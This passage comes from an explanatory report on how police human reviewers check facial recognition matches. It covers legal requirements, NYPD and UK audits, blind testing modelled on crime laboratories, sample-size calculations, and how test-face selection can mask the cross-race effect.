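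Washington State's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" of decisions that have legal effects. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. An agency must test the software under operational conditions before using it. It must also publish the software's false match rate, the possible effects on protected groups, and its plan for dealing with error rates above 1%.

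Virginia police may use only an algorithm that has found the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. The law also calls for a procedure for a second examiner to confirm the first result. The 98% figure does not limit false matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the British algorithm at a threshold of 0.80 found the right person 99% of the time but returned a wrong person in 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the gallery. An algorithm with these results would pass Virginia's 98% rule, though the rule on demographic differences might exclude it.

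The EU, Washington and Virginia laws do not mention the cross-race effect. Detroit's training covers race, but in relation to the software's errors. American courts have addressed the effect in eyewitness identifications. In *People v. Boone* (2017), New York's highest court ruled that when an eyewitness and a defendant appear to be of different races, a judge must normally warn the jury about the effect if a party asks. But a reviewer compares the faces long before a trial, and if the case ends early, no jury will hear about the comparison.

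### What auditors have found

New York City's Department of Investigation released the latest audit of the city's police face searches on 17 November 2026. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, auditors found that the NYPD largely complied with a 2020 city law requiring it to publish policies on its surveillance technology, but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes the roughly 26,000 searches in 2025, a third of which no supervisor reviewed, to the NYPD's Intelligence Division.

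Nearly 9,000 searches therefore lacked the final check that the NYPD cites as a safeguard. The number would be more informative if it covered only searches that produced a name, since a missing signature does no harm to an innocent person when the reviewer has already rejected every candidate. CaraComp also reports that investigators broke department policy by running searches with public photographs of well-known people in place of the person they wanted. Careful review cannot correct that mistake, because the reviewer is comparing each candidate with the wrong face.

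The audit followed a complaint by public defenders at the Legal Aid Society, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). The letter describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident. Williams says the suspect was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody, and the case was later dismissed. Legal Aid told The Chief that it had seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years.

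The police inspector general's first report under the 2020 law had also found that the NYPD largely complied but needed to be clearer about its technology, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*. The department rejected 14 of the inspector general's 15 recommendations on the law. The Daily Dot reports that two of those concerned how the NYPD used and audited facial recognition.

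State auditors found in 2023 that the NYPD recognised the potential for bias but had set no standard for acceptable accuracy, according to *State Audit Recommends Stronger Oversight of NYC's Artificial Intelligence Programs*. McDonough (2026), *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, reports that the city as a whole had only partly carried out the auditors' recommendations by August 2026. *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, an account of released police records on the activist site CounterVortex, reports that the department stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 because the error rates were too high. It does not specify whether the errors were the software's or the reviewers'.

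In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has audited five police forces. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better in live recognition than in searches after a crime. Before its audit, Essex Police had paused live recognition because it found possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

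Regulators also depend on what police and governments tell them. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner complained that her office had only just learned of bias in the national search algorithm, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Auditors can check from records whether a second person approved a match. To find out whether that person would have noticed an incorrect match, they need to use test cases with known answers. White and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that trials of live facial recognition had not reported the accuracy of the human operators. They recommended that each organisation test its software and staff together, using its own procedures and images typical of its casework.

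### Blind testing in crime laboratories

Crime laboratories have long given their examiners proficiency tests. In an open test, examiners know that the case isn't real, so they may take more care than usual. In a blind test, the laboratory disguises the case as ordinary work.

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in 2015 and extended it to several kinds of evidence, including drugs, firearms and fingerprints. Its quality staff, who know the right answers, prepare mock evidence and submit it through the normal channels. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

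Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. These tests let a manager measure how people respond to something they rarely see, so they also address a problem that police reviewers may have after a long run of correct matches.

### A blind test for face reviewers

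A police department could adapt the method by adding known false matches to its ordinary searches:

1. Recruit volunteers of several races who are not in the gallery, and photograph them with the kinds of camera that produce real probe images.
2. Search for them with the department's usual software and settings. Every candidate will be wrong. In some of the lists, include another photograph of the volunteer, taken some years earlier, to provide a correct match.
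3. Have a coordinator outside the unit submit the searches as ordinary requests, with realistic case details, and send the same candidate lists to reviewers of different races.
4. Record each reviewer's first and final answers, confidence and time spent.
5. Stop any match from reaching a detective, and delete it from the case system, so that no innocent candidate becomes a suspect.

Reviewers should know that the department runs such tests, but not which searches are tests. The coordinator would have to keep the proportion of lists that include the right person close to its usual level, since a sudden run of such lists could make reviewers more likely to say "same".

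Sending the same lists to reviewers of different races separates the cross-race effect from the difficulty of the faces. Suppose the test produced these false acceptance rates:

| Reviewers | White lookalikes | Black lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 20% |
| Black | 14% | 16% |

Black reviewers also accepted more of the Black lookalikes, which suggests that those faces were harder to tell apart. On average, reviewers accepted 14% of lookalikes of their own race and 17% of those of the other race, so the cross-race effect accounts for three points of the white reviewers' eight-point gap and the harder faces account for the other five. If the department had tested only its white reviewers, it might have blamed the cross-race effect for the whole gap. In this example, the department would protect innocent Black people more by getting better software than by eliminating the cross-race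 effect.

The department needs to count missed matches as well as false ones to calculate each reviewer's sensitivity and criterion (how readily they declare a match). The time records could show whether reviewers hurry through faces of another race. Repeating the test after adding fillers, hiding the scores or bringing in a second reviewer would show whether the change had reduced errors.

### How many comparisons the test needs

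A small test can easily miss a real difference. To compare two false acceptance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent comparisons needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. The test should detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, and should report a difference that doesn't exist only 5% of the time. For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 683. A slightly more exact version gives 686, so a department should plan for about 690 per group. The requirement rises steeply as the gap narrows:

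| False acceptance rates | Comparisons per group |
|---|---|
| 25% and 37% (York students with Asian faces) | 230 |
| 21% and 30% (the earlier hypothetical example) | 370 |
| 10% and 15% | 690 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 |

All of these must be lookalikes, since a reviewer cannot falsely accept a correct match. Measuring missed matches takes additional comparisons.

The test with Black and white reviewers contrasts own-race with other-race comparisons. With 1,380 comparisons in total, each combination of reviewer race and face race would get 345. That is enough to detect the gap if both groups of reviewers accept 10% of own-race lookalikes and 15% of other-race ones. If only the white reviewers do worse with the other race, the average gap is halved and the test needs nearly 5,000 comparisons. This is plausible, because in memory research white participants have shown a much larger rise in false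 alarms with other-race faces than Black participants have.

Repeated answers from the same person are not fully independent, because a lenient reviewer tends to be lenient throughout. Suppose 14 reviewers each judge 50 lookalikes, and the correlation between any two answers by the same reviewer is 0.05. Their 700 answers then estimate the reviewers' average error rate only as precisely as about 200 independent answers would. This loss of precision matters most when a department compares white reviewers with Black reviewers on the same faces. It matters less for the cross-race effect, because every reviewer judges faces of both races and general leniency largely cancels out.

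Using too few faces creates a similar problem, as it did for Edakoth and colleagues. A department should use hundreds of lookalikes instead of showing the same few to everyone.

A unit of ten reviewers who each received one test lookalike a week would produce about 500 comparisons a year and need nearly three years to reach 1,380. If only one of the ten were Black, the results for Black reviewers would describe only that person. Small units would therefore have to pool their results, using the same test lists and recording the same information. British forces already share a national gallery, which would make pooling easier. For a unit as busy as the NYPD's Intelligence Division, 1,380 test searches would add about 5% to a year's work, though the unit would still need enough reviewers of each race.

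### Choosing the test faces

The choice of faces for a test can hide the cross-race effect. In *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues (2023) created the Cross-Race Test from a university collection with photographs of 117 Black people and 2,411 white people. They used an open-source algorithm to find pairs of photographs in which different people looked alike or the same person looked different. This left 83 pairs.

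They then gave the pairs to 54 Black and 51 white volunteers. Using answers from the first 37 people, they kept the 20 hardest pairs, ten Black and ten white. In half of each group, both faces belonged to the same person. The table gives the median AUC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Viewers | Black faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.64 | 0.60 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the final test showed no cross-race effect. But the researchers had deliberately chosen pairs that were about equally hard for both groups of viewers, so the result can't show that the effect is absent in general. Suppose that, on a pool of pairs of Black faces, Black viewers are right 80% of the time and white viewers 74%. If a test designer keeps only the pairs on which both groups score the same, the six-point gap disappears, although neither group has become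 better or worse at matching faces.

The selection had other weaknesses. The answers of 37 people, 26 white and 11 Black, determined which pairs were hardest and also counted in the final results. Scores were so close to guessing that one group had little room to do worse than another. Only five pairs showed two different Black people, too few to give a reliable false acceptance rate for Black faces.

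Jeckeln and colleagues mainly wanted to compare people with software. Two leading commercial systems got every pair right. Two open-source algorithms did much worse, and one of them scored 1.00 with the white pairs but 0.72 with the Black pairs. Faces that are equally hard for people may therefore not be equally hard for software.

Jeckeln and O'Toole designed the Cross-race Triad Identity Matching test differently. Each item has three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and the viewer picks the odd one out. The test has 25 items with African American faces and 25 with white faces. The designers made the two sets about equally hard on average across all viewers, without requiring African American and white viewers to score the same on each set. That left room for a cross-race effect, and one appeared:

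| Viewers | African American faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 74% | 71% |
| White | 72% | 75% |

Both groups did three points better with faces of their own race. This difference is only just significant (p = 0.041), and it seems to come from the same 68 people whose answers guided the choice of items. A new group of viewers would give a firmer estimate.

The designers also used item response theory, a statistical method that places the difficulty of each item and the ability of each person on one scale. With it, designers can build equally hard versions of a test, so that a department can retest reviewers on new faces. They can also check whether a test has enough hard items to distinguish good reviewers from excellent ones. In this test, the average item difficulty was slightly below the average viewer's ability, so the test may need harder items for examiners and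 super-recognisers.

The triad test could help a department select reviewers, but it cannot measure false acceptances or detect a reviewer who is too ready to say "same". Two of the three photographs always show the same person, so the viewer never has to decide that nobody matches. A department would need the blind test for that, with lookalikes taken directly from its own searches. It should not adjust the selection to make faces of each race equally difficult to tell apart, because the unequal difficulty is part of the risk to innocent people.
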